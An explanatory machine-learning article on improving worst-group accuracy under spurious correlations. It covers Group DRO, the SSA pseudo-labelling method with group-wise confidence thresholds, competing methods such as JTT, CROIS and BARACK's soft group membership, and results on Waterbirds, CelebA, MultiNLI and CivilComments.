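# Propagating a few group annotations to a full training set by semi-supervised pseudo-labelling

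## Shortcuts, groups and the shortage of group labels

A classifier often relies on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the class in most of the training data but does not define it. Its average accuracy stays high because most test examples follow the same pattern, but its accuracy drops on those that don't. The best-known remedy requires every training example to be labelled with the value of that feature, and few datasets have these labels. Since about 2021, researchers have therefore tried labelling a small part of the data by hand, training a model to predict the missing labels, and applying the remedy with the predicted labels.

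The standard illustration is the Waterbirds dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images are birds cut out of one photo collection and pasted onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds against a forest.

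Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is a photo, $y_i$ its class, and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training photos correctly, and a network learns to recognize forest or water more easily than the shape of a bird. Only 56 of the photos, about 1.2%, show a waterbird on land, so classifying them correctly does little to reduce the average loss that ERM minimizes.

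In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured the damage on a ResNet-50, a common image network. The ERM model correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water, but only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy was 97.3% when each group was weighted by its share of the training set. Averaged over the test photos, where half of each class has the unusual background, its accuracy was about 86%.

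The background is the *spurious attribute* in this example because it correlates with the class in most training examples but does not define the class. A *group* is all examples with the same class and the same value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. A *minority group* breaks the usual pairing and is rare in training. *Worst-group accuracy* is test accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, here 72.6%.

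Longer training does not solve the problem. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM network until it classified every training photo correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but its worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%. The network had fitted those 56 photos without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

### Training for the worst-off group

Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average in the ERM objective with a maximum. Their version of group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) solves

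$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

where $g_i$ is the group of example $i$ and $n_g$ the number of training examples in group $g$. The waterbirds on land now have an average of their own. Whenever it is the highest of the four, it is the whole objective, however few photos stand behind it.

Picking out the worst group at every step makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and adjusts it gradually. At each step it draws a group at random, draws an example from that group and computes the loss. It multiplies the group's weight by $\exp(\eta \times \text{loss})$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. It then takes a gradient step on the example's loss, scaled by the group's new weight. With the default step size of 0.01, a group whose loss stays 1.9 above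 another's will outweigh it by a factor of about 6.7 after 100 draws of each. Once the first group's loss falls below that of the other groups, weight moves back to them.

Every step of this cycle needs the group label, because without it the algorithm cannot determine which average an example belongs to or which weight its loss should raise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore assume that each training example includes an input, a class and a group label. The trained classifier takes only the input, so it needs no group labels at test time.

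Group DRO works only with strong regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. If the loss is near zero on every training example, it is also near zero in every group, so the worst-group loss gives no more guidance than the average loss. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Group DRO and ERM both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% under standard settings. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, accuracy rose to 86.7% for Group DRO and fell to 37.8% for ERM.

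A further correction compensates for small groups overfitting more by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest, and adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. The group sizes come from the labels, so wrong labels would distort this correction too.

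After a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on the language dataset MultiNLI, compared with 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for ERM. Sampling equally often from every group is simpler and needs the same labels. It came close to Group DRO on the two image datasets (88.0% and 83.3%) but fell below ERM on MultiNLI (64.8%). *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar gap in theory, for a constructed family of problems for linear classifiers in which the rare groups make up a share $\alpha$ of the data. As $\alpha$ shrinks, ERM's worst-group accuracy falls towards zero in proportion to $\alpha$, while Group DRO's approaches 100%.

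Group DRO can evidently tolerate some mismatch between the groups in training and the groups that matter, at least when the substitute attribute tracks the real one closely. In an early experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender annotation in CelebA and gave Group DRO a related one, whether the person wears lipstick, together with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Training over all 64 resulting groups still gave 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, about eight points below the result with the true attribute but far above the 37.8% of ERM.

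### The four benchmarks

Most work on the problem uses the same four datasets. The table gives the group sizes for the two image datasets, as listed in *Mind the GAP* (2024), and the ERM accuracies from Liu and colleagues.

| Group | Training examples | Validation examples | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 73.3% |
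| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 96.3% |
| CelebA: non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 95.1% |
| CelebA: non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 99.3% |
| CelebA: blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 89.1% |
| CelebA: blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 47.2% |

In CelebA, the task is to classify whether a person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. The pattern is more lopsided than in Waterbirds because blond men are the only minority group. Non-blond women also go against the association between women and blond hair, but they are the largest group. Men make up 42% of the training set but under 6% of its blond people.

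MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", because the people who wrote the contradictions often used these words. Three classes and two attribute values make six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation and follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

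The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious attributes are mentions of eight demographic identities, including Black, Muslim and female. Evaluation uses 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and class, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four groups defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% with ERM to 69.9% with group DRO. Balancing the two classes achieves about as much without any group labels, so CivilComments provides the weakest evidence of the four datasets for the value of group annotation.

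### A small annotated subset

All four benchmarks come with complete group labels, which makes them useful for comparing methods, but real datasets seldom have them. For a dataset like CivilComments, annotators have to mark every identity that each comment mentions. Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, point out that privacy can also make such labels hard to collect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several correction methods on small, heavily skewed image datasets and found that dependence on group labels still hinders their practical use.

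The usual compromise assumes a large set of examples with class labels only and a much smaller set, the *annotated subset*, in which a person has also labelled the spurious attribute. Since the class is always known, the attribute is the only missing part of the group label. In experiments, researchers usually hide the group labels of the training split and use the benchmark's validation split as the annotated subset, which gives 1,199 annotated photos for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA.

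This choice makes Waterbirds easier than it looks. Its validation split contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set has. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in that split to get stable measurements for the rare groups, and cautioned that a validation set in practice would normally be as skewed as the training data. CelebA is closer to that situation, since blond men make up about 0.9% of both its training and validation splits. Delzer and Bender kept the skew in their validation sets and found that the shortage of minority examples made tuning unreliable.

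The first methods for this setting did not train on the annotations. Liu and colleagues' Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ERM model briefly, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model with those examples upweighted (by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds). The misclassified set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, although only 19.1% of the set were waterbirds on land. JTT uses the annotations to choose settings, such as how long to train the first model.

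*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) proposes EIIL, which also starts from an ERM model. It splits the training data into two parts so that the same output of that model goes with different classes in the two parts. On Waterbirds, this roughly separates birds on matching backgrounds from birds on mismatched ones. A robust method such as Group DRO then trains on the two parts as if they were groups. Here too, the group annotations are used only for tuning.

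Group labels matter a great deal even when they are used only for tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for worst-group accuracy, it reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. When they tuned it for average accuracy, which requires no group labels, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% and 40.6%. Relatively few annotations were enough for tuning, though, and JTT still scored 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation split (119 photos). It remained several points below Group DRO with full group labels on both datasets, which led researchers to ask whether the annotations would be more useful as training data.

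### Pseudo-labels and confidence thresholds

A model trained on the annotated subset to predict the spurious attribute, and through it the group, is a *group predictor*. The labels it assigns to the remaining examples are *pseudo-labels*. Both the term and the basic technique come from semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In the form that Dong-Hyun Lee proposed in 2013, a model predicts a category for each unlabelled example, and training then treats the most probable category as if it were the true label. An example counts only if the model gives that category a probability above a *confidence threshold* $\tau$. For unlabelled examples $u_1, \dots, u_N$ the extra loss is

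$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\max_c p(c \mid u_j) \ge \tau\big]\,\big(-\log p(\hat{c}_j \mid u_j)\big)$$

where $p(c \mid u_j)$ is the predicted probability of category $c$ and $\hat{c}_j$ is the most probable category.

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) improved pseudo-labelling by taking the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image, flipped or shifted by a few pixels, and training the model to give the same answer on a heavily distorted copy. With 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, the error rate was about 5%, compared with 50% for plain pseudo-labelling. The confidence threshold was 0.95. Few examples pass it early in training, and more do as the model grows confident, so training moves from easy examples to harder ones without a separate schedule.

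That progression disadvantages rare categories. Frequent categories supply more of the training signal, so the model becomes confident about them first. Their examples then cross the threshold and enter the loss, which raises confidence in those categories further. Examples of a rare category stay below the threshold or cross it with a wrong pseudo-label, which the model then trains on.

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, measured the effect on a skewed version of CIFAR-10, with 500 labelled images in the largest category and 5 in the smallest. Training on the labelled images alone gave an average *recall* (the share of a category's true members that the model finds) of 42.1%, and FixMatch raised it to 65.6%. The geometric mean of the ten recalls, which drops steeply if any one of them is near zero, rose only from 25.5% to 26.8%. The difference between the two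 rises implies that recall fell in some categories.

The imbalance is harder to see for a group predictor, because the attribute it predicts may itself be well balanced. CelebA has tens of thousands of both men and women, but 94% of its blond people are women. A gender predictor can therefore rely on hair colour, which is the same shortcut in reverse. It would then mislabel blond men, the group that is most important to identify for Group DRO.

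Researchers disagree about how to respond to this risk. Some think a good enough group predictor makes it manageable, and would assign every example its most likely group. Nam and colleagues take this position with Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which adjusts the confidence thresholds to protect small groups. Others object that a single label discards the predictor's uncertainty. They prefer *soft membership*, a probability for each group, which lets an uncertain photo count partly towards two groups. Still others would not estimate the missing labels at all, either for privacy or because errors in the estimates can do harm. They would use the annotations in another way, as in Worst-off DRO, which minimizes an upper bound on the Group DRO loss.

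## The case for giving every example its most likely group

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. If a model can predict the spurious attribute well, the simplest approach is to use its most likely prediction for each example and run Group DRO on the resulting groups. The rest of the method stays the same, and any other robust method that assumes full annotation can use the same labels. Some of the predictions will be wrong, but Sagawa and colleagues' lipstick experiment gives some reason to think that Group DRO can still work when the groups only approximate the true ones.

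Nam and colleagues made the fullest case for this approach with Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), presented at ICLR 2022. They kept the number of annotations fixed and asked how high worst-group accuracy could go if a method also trained on them, instead of using them only for tuning as JTT does. SSA first trains a group predictor and uses it to label the whole training set, then trains the final classifier using those labels.

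### Training the group predictor

SSA first divides the annotated subset into halves, one for training predictors and one for checking them. It then divides the unannotated training set into $K$ equal parts, with $K = 3$ in all the experiments, and trains three predictors. Each predictor learns from two of the parts and labels the third.

The predictor is the same kind of network as the final classifier (ResNet-50 for images, BERT for text) and starts from pretrained weights. Given an input $x$, it outputs a probability $\hat{p}(a \mid x)$ for each value $a$ of the spurious attribute. On CelebA, it predicts gender from the photo alone, and SSA combines this prediction with the known hair colour to get the group.

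Let $L$ be the annotated half used for training, $U$ the two unannotated parts, and $\hat{a}(x)$ the attribute value with the highest predicted probability. The loss is the average of $-\log \hat{p}(a \mid x)$ over $L$ plus a pseudo-label loss over $U$, which uses $\hat{a}(x)$ as the label and applies a confidence threshold $\tau$, as in the FixMatch method of Sohn and colleagues. Unlike FixMatch, SSA does not use lightly and heavily altered copies of each image.

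At every training step, SSA draws equal numbers of annotated and unannotated examples, 64 of each for images. In the smallest CelebA experiment, the predictor trains on 494 annotated photos and 108,513 unannotated ones. If SSA drew batches of 64 from the combined pool, only about one batch in four would contain an annotated photo. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) had already found that pseudo-labelling works better when every batch contains a minimum number of examples with true labels.

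### A separate threshold for each group

Nam and colleagues measured how strongly a single threshold favours the frequent groups by counting the CelebA photos that pass it. Their annotated subset was 5% of the validation split, or 993 photos, of which only 8 showed blond men. They used half of the subset for training, so the predictor had 4 annotated photos of blond men to learn from.

| CelebA, 5% of the validation split | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
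|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated photos used for training | 213 | 206 | 71 | 4 |
| Unannotated photos available | 47,750 | 44,617 | 15,240 | 906 |
| Pseudo-labelled photos used, fixed threshold | 45,897 | 43,201 | 15,344 | 712 |
| Pseudo-labelled photos used, group-wise thresholds | 501 | 528 | 681 | 716 |

The first two rows count photos by their true group, and the last two by the group that the predictor assigned.

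With the fixed threshold, about 97% of the unannotated photos entered the loss. Photos labelled as blond men made up 0.68% of these, below the true share of 0.83%. The predictor confidently labelled 15,344 photos as blond women, although the data contained only 15,240. Hair colour is known for every photo, so at least 104 of the 906 blond men must have entered the loss as women.

Of the blond people in the loss, 96% had the pseudo-label "woman", which reinforces the hair-colour shortcut.

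SSA counters this by giving each group its own threshold. It finds the group with the fewest annotated training examples, $g_{\min}$, and fixes that group's threshold at 0.95. For every other group $g$, it picks the lowest threshold $\tau_g$ that satisfies

$$|L_g| + |U_g(\tau_g)| \;\le\; |L_{g_{\min}}| + |U_{g_{\min}}(0.95)|$$

where $L_g$ contains the annotated training examples in group $g$, and $U_g(\tau)$ the unannotated examples that the predictor assigns to $g$ with a probability of at least $\tau$. In the loss, an example of class $y$ now has to pass the threshold $\tau_{(y, \hat{a}(x))}$ of its predicted group instead of the common $\tau$.

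The right-hand side works as a quota. In the CelebA run, 712 photos labelled as blond men passed the 0.95 threshold, and the 4 annotated ones bring the quota to 716. Non-blond women already had 213 annotated photos, so they needed only about 500 more. SSA predicted that group with a probability above 0.95 for 32,926 photos and used the 501 with the highest probability. The reported counts do not follow the rule exactly, but the totals for the four groups, including annotated photos, are all between 714 and 752. SSA recalculates the thresholds at every step, so the quota grows as the predictor becomes confident about more blond men.

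Blond men now make up 29.5% of the unannotated photos in the loss. The blond photos are split about evenly between the two genders, so hair colour no longer helps to predict gender. To get this balance, SSA leaves out almost all of the unannotated data when it trains the predictor. Only 2,426 photos, about 2%, contributed to the loss at this point.

The next table shows how this affects recall in each group. The last row for each annotation level shows SSA without the three-way split of the unannotated data.

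| Recall on CelebA | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *5% of the validation split* | | | | |
| Annotated photos only | 88.0% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 68.7% |
| Fixed threshold | 92.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 67.8% |
| Group-wise thresholds (SSA) | 83.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 75.7% |
| SSA without splitting | 83.4% | 89.5% | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| *10% of the validation split* | | | | |
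| Annotated photos only | 90.2% | 90.3% | 97.0% | 70.4% |
| Fixed threshold | 94.2% | 95.5% | 98.8% | 76.4% |
| Group-wise thresholds (SSA) | 89.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% | 83.6% |
| SSA without splitting | 86.9% | 91.5% | 94.9% | 76.3% |

At the 5% level, ordinary pseudo-labelling improved recall for the three large groups and slightly reduced it for blond men. Group-wise thresholds raised recall for blond men by about eight points but lowered it for the other three groups. Recall for non-blond women fell to 83.3%, below that of a predictor trained on the annotated photos alone.

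Mistakes among the non-blond people probably do little harm, because they move photos between two very large groups that even ERM classifies well. The drop for blond women is more concerning, because every blond woman labelled as a man joins the small predicted group of blond men and lowers its precision. At the 10% level, SSA's recall for blond men was 13 points higher than that of a predictor trained only on annotated photos. This is Nam and colleagues' main evidence that training on the unannotated examples is worthwhile, although BARACK does not do so.

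### Self-confirmation and the three-way split

Pseudo-labelling can reinforce a predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor labels a blond man as a woman, with a probability high enough to pass the threshold. The loss for that photo is $-\log \hat{p}(\text{woman} \mid x)$, which falls as the probability rises, so the next training step raises the probability. This makes the wrong label more likely to pass the threshold again. If the same model later provides the photo's final label, it will almost certainly repeat the mistake.

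Nam and colleagues call this self-confirmation. Arazo and colleagues call it confirmation bias, and add that a model affected by it tends to be hard to correct later.

The three-way split breaks this loop for individual photos, because the model that gives a photo its final label did not train on that photo and so could not reinforce its own first guess about it. In principle, it would be best to leave out one example at a time and train on all the others, but that would require one model per example. Nam and colleagues used three parts for simplicity and suggest that more might work better.

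On CelebA, splitting raised recall for blond men from 71.7% to 75.7% at the 5% level and from 76.3% to 83.6% at the 10% level. At 10%, removing the split hurt results as much as returning to a fixed threshold. Splitting cannot correct an error that all three models share. If each model learns that blond hair means a woman, each will mislabel the blond men in the part it has not seen. Only the group-wise thresholds address this error.

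Splitting made almost no difference on Waterbirds. With 10% of the validation split, it changed the lowest recall of any group from 91.3% to 92.1%, and with 5% from 85.2% to 85.1%. Landbirds on land, the largest group, had the lowest recall, while waterbirds on land, a minority group, reached 94.6% and 91.1%. This is probably because the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation split are balanced, so the predictor does not learn from the annotated photos to infer the background from the bird. CelebA is the more demanding test because its annotated photos are skewed.

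Nam and colleagues write that splitting also improves the final classifier's worst-group accuracy. Their tables compare only recall, both for splitting and for the thresholds, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to the final result.

### Labelling every example and running Group DRO

The thresholds only control which examples the predictor learns from. Once training is over, SSA drops them and gives every example $i$ in the training set the group

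$$\hat{g}_i = \big(y_i,\; \arg\max_a \hat{p}(a \mid x_i)\big)$$

where $\hat{p}$ comes from the model that did not train on $x_i$. A photo with a 51% probability of showing a man gets the same label as one with 99%. Nam and colleagues justify this on the grounds that it keeps the whole training set available for the next phase.

Group DRO then trains the final classifier with these groups in place of the true ones. This training doesn't use the annotated subset directly, but tuning still requires it. Nam and colleagues chose the predictor's settings by its lowest recall on the held-out half of the annotated subset, and the final classifier's settings by worst-group accuracy on the whole subset. A given annotation can therefore influence the result twice. For the two language datasets, they used Liu and colleagues' settings instead of searching for their own.

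### Results on the four benchmarks

In the main experiments, the annotated subset was either the benchmark's full validation split or a random 5% of it. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs for the methods that Nam and colleagues ran. The figures for ERM and JTT come from Liu and colleagues.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | SSA, full validation split | SSA, 5% of the split | Group DRO, all true labels |
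|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 89.0 ± 0.6% | 87.1 ± 0.7% | 89.2 ± 0.2% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 89.8 ± 1.3% | 86.7 ± 1.1% | 88.5 ± 1.2% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 76.6 ± 0.7% | 76.5 ± 1.9% | 76.6 ± 0.4% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9 ± 2.0% | 69.5 ± 1.2% | 69.1 ± 1.5% |

On all four datasets, SSA with the full validation split performed about as well as Group DRO with every true group label. The largest difference, 1.3 points in SSA's favour on CelebA, was about one standard deviation. SSA's average accuracy was also within 1.5 points of Group DRO's. SSA's lead over JTT was largest on CelebA, at almost nine points, and smallest on CivilComments, where it was well within the spread.

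The results with 5% of the split are arguably more impressive. On CelebA, SSA used the gender labels of 993 of the 182,637 people in the training and validation sets, about 0.5%, and lost about three points. On MultiNLI, it used 4,123 of 288,637 sentence pairs, about 1.4%, and lost almost nothing.

CelebA also provides the best evidence that Group DRO can tolerate wrong group labels. With 10% of the validation split annotated, the predictor mislabelled about one blond man in six, yet the final classifier's worst-group accuracy was 90.0%, no worse than that of Group DRO with the true labels. With 5% annotated, the predictor mislabelled almost a quarter of the blond men, and worst-group accuracy fell to 86.7%, a much smaller drop than the one in recall for blond men.

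How close SSA comes to full annotation depends on which Group DRO results it is compared with. Nam and colleagues compared it with their own Group DRO runs. Compared with the more thoroughly tuned Group DRO models that Liu and colleagues reported, SSA is 2.4 points behind on Waterbirds and 1.1 behind on MultiNLI, but still slightly ahead on CelebA and level on CivilComments.

In an independent rerun, SSA scored lower than first reported but still came close to full annotation. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, implemented SSA in a common software package and obtained 85.1 ± 1.3% on Waterbirds instead of 89.0%. They contacted SSA's authors but could not explain the gap. Group DRO with true labels scored 85.7 ± 0.8% in the same package. With random initial weights instead of a pretrained network, SSA fell to 47.8% and Group DRO to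 50.7%. Both scores are about chance, so the Waterbirds results depend heavily on features learned in pretraining.

A different challenge came from CROIS, a method that uses the same annotations without predicting any groups. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) trained an ordinary ERM network on the unannotated data, then retrained only its last layer by Group DRO on half of the annotated subset. They used the other half to select the model. With the full validation split, CROIS scored 90.9% on Waterbirds, 88.5% on CelebA, 77.4% on MultiNLI and 70.3% on CivilComments. It beat SSA on three of the four datasets, but the margin was clearly larger than the spread only on Waterbirds.

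The comparison stays close when there are fewer annotations, as the worst-group accuracies below show.

| Share of the validation split annotated | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: JTT | 86.7% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 76.0% |
| Waterbirds: SSA | 89.0% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 87.1% |
| Waterbirds: CROIS | 90.9% | 90.4% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| CelebA: JTT | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |
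| CelebA: SSA | 89.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| CelebA: CROIS | 88.5% | 89.6% | 87.6% | 87.3% |

With 10% of the Waterbirds split, SSA's predictor trained on 58 annotated photos, including 6 from the smallest group, and the final classifier lost only 0.1 points. SSA and CROIS both hold up far better than JTT with 5% of the split, and neither consistently beats the other. CROIS used default settings with the full split, but Nguyen and colleagues had to tune it further for smaller fractions. These results support training on the annotations instead of using them only for tuning. They are weaker evidence that predicting every example's group is the best way to train on them.

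SSA was still a competitive baseline in October 2026. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, listed the same SSA scores as the 2022 paper on the three benchmarks the two papers share. Among methods that use group labels only from the validation split, SSA came second on CelebA. The paper's own method, POTER, came first with 90.4%. It reweights training examples by their similarity to annotated minority examples. SSA was further behind the best scores on Waterbirds (89.0%, against 90.9% for POTER) and CivilComments (69.9%, against 72.9% for LEIA, a method from 2026).

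Jo and colleagues also found that Group DRO is sensitive to wrong class labels. They flipped the class labels of randomly chosen training examples and ran Group DRO with true group annotations. With 10% of the labels flipped, its worst-group accuracy dropped from 90.6% to 72.9% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 66.9% on CelebA. With 30% flipped, it was 52.2% and 54.8%. They did not test SSA, but noted that any method that uses Group DRO as its second phase, as SSA does, is likely to share this weakness.

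A few wrong class labels do so much damage because the groups differ greatly in size. A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird counts as a waterbird on land, the smallest group. Flipping 10% of the labels would add about 350 of these photos to that group and leave it with only about 50 correctly labelled ones. Group DRO would then give the most weight to the mislabelled photos. Joshi and colleagues found the same mechanism in a dataset of digits on coloured backgrounds, where mislabelling just 0.1% of the examples reduced Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 56.9%. A perfect group predictor would not help, because the error is in the class label.

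### Another robust method, a test on CIFAR-10 and the running time

SSA outputs ordinary group labels, so the second phase does not have to be Group DRO. Nam and colleagues also tried the training procedure from *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022). In its original form, this procedure trains an ERM model and uses its predictions as a stand-in for the spurious attribute. It then trains a second network to give similar internal representations to examples of the same class with different ERM predictions, and dissimilar ones to examples of different classes with the same prediction.

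Nam and colleagues replaced the ERM predictions with SSA's pseudo-labels. For a waterbird on water, for instance, the procedure draws 16 waterbirds that SSA places on land (the set $B^+$) and 16 landbirds that it places on water ($B^-$). If $z_i$ is the representation of the first bird, the extra loss is

$$\frac{1}{|B^+|}\sum_{z^+ \in B^+} -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z^+ / T)}{\sum_{z \in B^+ \cup B^-} \exp(z_i \cdot z / T)}$$

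where $T$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pairs. The loss falls as the waterbirds move together and the landbird on water moves away, so the network has less reason to represent the background.

This version reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2 ± 0.2% on Waterbirds and 87.6 ± 0.3% on CelebA with pseudo-labels, compared with 90.0 ± 0.6% and 87.4 ± 0.9% with true labels. SSA's labels are therefore nearly as useful as true ones for two quite different robust methods, at least on these image datasets.

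The adaptive thresholds also work outside the problem of spurious attributes. In the test on skewed CIFAR-10 data, using a separate threshold for each category raised average recall from FixMatch's 65.6% to 86.1%. The geometric mean of recall rose from 26.8% to 85.7%, so the rare categories improved too. Training with full labels gave an average of 93.6% and a geometric mean of 93.5%.

Two methods built for imbalanced data, DARP and CReST, did less well, with average recalls of 75.6% and 77.4%. However, the test suited the adaptive thresholds, which admit equal numbers from each category, because only the labelled images were skewed and the unlabelled ones were spread evenly over the ten categories. CReST assumes that the labelled and unlabelled images have the same distribution, which was false here. CelebA's unannotated data is heavily skewed, so the CIFAR-10 gains do not carry over directly.

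SSA needs more compute than Group DRO alone, mainly because it trains three extra networks. On a single Nvidia Titan XP graphics card, training these predictors took about 9 hours for Waterbirds (Group DRO itself took 2.3), 6 for CelebA (12), 12 for MultiNLI (6.2) and 21 for CivilComments (12.5). Nam and colleagues did not try to shorten this phase, and JTT also needs an extra network. CROIS needs less compute because it trains one network and then adjusts only the last layer.

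### What people still have to provide

SSA needs fewer annotations but still needs some, as Nam and colleagues concede in their conclusion. Someone must first discover that a classifier is using an attribute such as the background or a person's gender, and then label that attribute in the annotated subset. SSA does not help with the discovery, because its predictor cannot learn an attribute that nobody has thought to label. Delzer and Bender similarly note that Group DRO in practice often requires manual labelling or a tool such as SpRAy to find the groups.

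Nam and colleagues caution that when the groups are demographic, high accuracy for the worst-off group does not guarantee fair treatment of each person in it. They advise against reading their scores as a measure of justice.

The annotated subset also has to contain members of the minority group, and a random sample may include very few. In CelebA's validation split, only about one photo in 109 shows a blond man. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the class labels, which are already available, to choose what to annotate. An annotator who looked only at the photos labelled blond would find a man in about one in 17.

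## The case for keeping the group predictor's uncertainty

Giving every photo its most likely group, as SSA does, can leave many members of a minority group assigned to the wrong group. For example, suppose a training set contains 1,000 blond faces. The group predictor is certain about 800 of them, 40 men and 760 women. The other 200 are ambiguous, perhaps because the photos are blurred, and the predictor gives each a 0.3 probability of showing a man. If that probability is correct, about 60 of the 200 are men.

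"Woman" is the most likely label for every ambiguous face, so assigning the most likely label puts all 200 among the women, including the 60 men. The training set has about 100 blond men, but the group used by Group DRO would contain only 40 of them, all easy to recognize. A better predictor could not prevent this, because the ambiguous photos do not contain the information needed to tell the men from the women.

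Two methods keep the weight of these men. Soft membership counts each of the 200 ambiguous faces as 0.3 of a blond man and 0.7 of a blond woman, which adds 60 to the size of the men's group. Random sampling gives each face a single label drawn with those probabilities, so about 60 of the faces get the label "man".

Sampling produces more wrong labels than always picking the most likely label. Only about 18 of the 60 faces labelled as men would show men, and 42 men would still be labelled as women, so about 84 labels would be wrong instead of 60. But Group DRO uses the labels only to compute each group's average loss, and those averages can be right even when many individual labels are wrong.

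### Why sampled labels leave the group losses unchanged

Sohoni and colleagues prove this in an appendix to *BARACK*. Let $z$ be the true group of an example with input $x$ and class $y$, and let $\tilde z$ be a label sampled from the correct probabilities, so that $P(\tilde z = g \mid x, y) = P(z = g \mid x, y)$. Averaging over all examples gives $P(\tilde z = g) = P(z = g)$, and Bayes' rule then gives

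$$P(x,y \mid \tilde z = g) = \frac{P(\tilde z = g \mid x,y)\,P(x,y)}{P(\tilde z = g)} = \frac{P(z = g \mid x,y)\,P(x,y)}{P(z = g)} = P(x,y \mid z = g)$$

The examples labelled $g$ thus have the same distribution as the true members of $g$. Since the loss depends only on $x$ and $y$, any classifier has the same expected loss on both sets.

In the example, the 60 actual men are in effect a random draw from the 200 ambiguous faces, because nothing in the photos sets them apart. Another random draw of 60 has the same expected loss. Soft membership also gives this expected loss, but without depending on which 60 faces are drawn.

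Theorem 3 in *BARACK* extends the result to probabilities that are slightly wrong. Let $r$ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities for any example. (Formally it is the total variation distance, which for two attribute values is the difference between the predicted and the true probability.) Let $q$ be the share of the rarest group and $n$ the number of training examples. With high probability, the final classifier's worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

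$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{r}{q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The proof pairs each sampled label with one drawn from the true probabilities, in such a way that the two differ with probability at most $r$. The sampled labels then behave like correct labels with an error rate of $r$.

Sohoni and colleagues derive the same expression for most-likely labels, but their $r$ is the predictor's error rate, which cannot reach zero when some photos are ambiguous. The $r$ in Theorem 3 is zero whenever the probabilities are correct.

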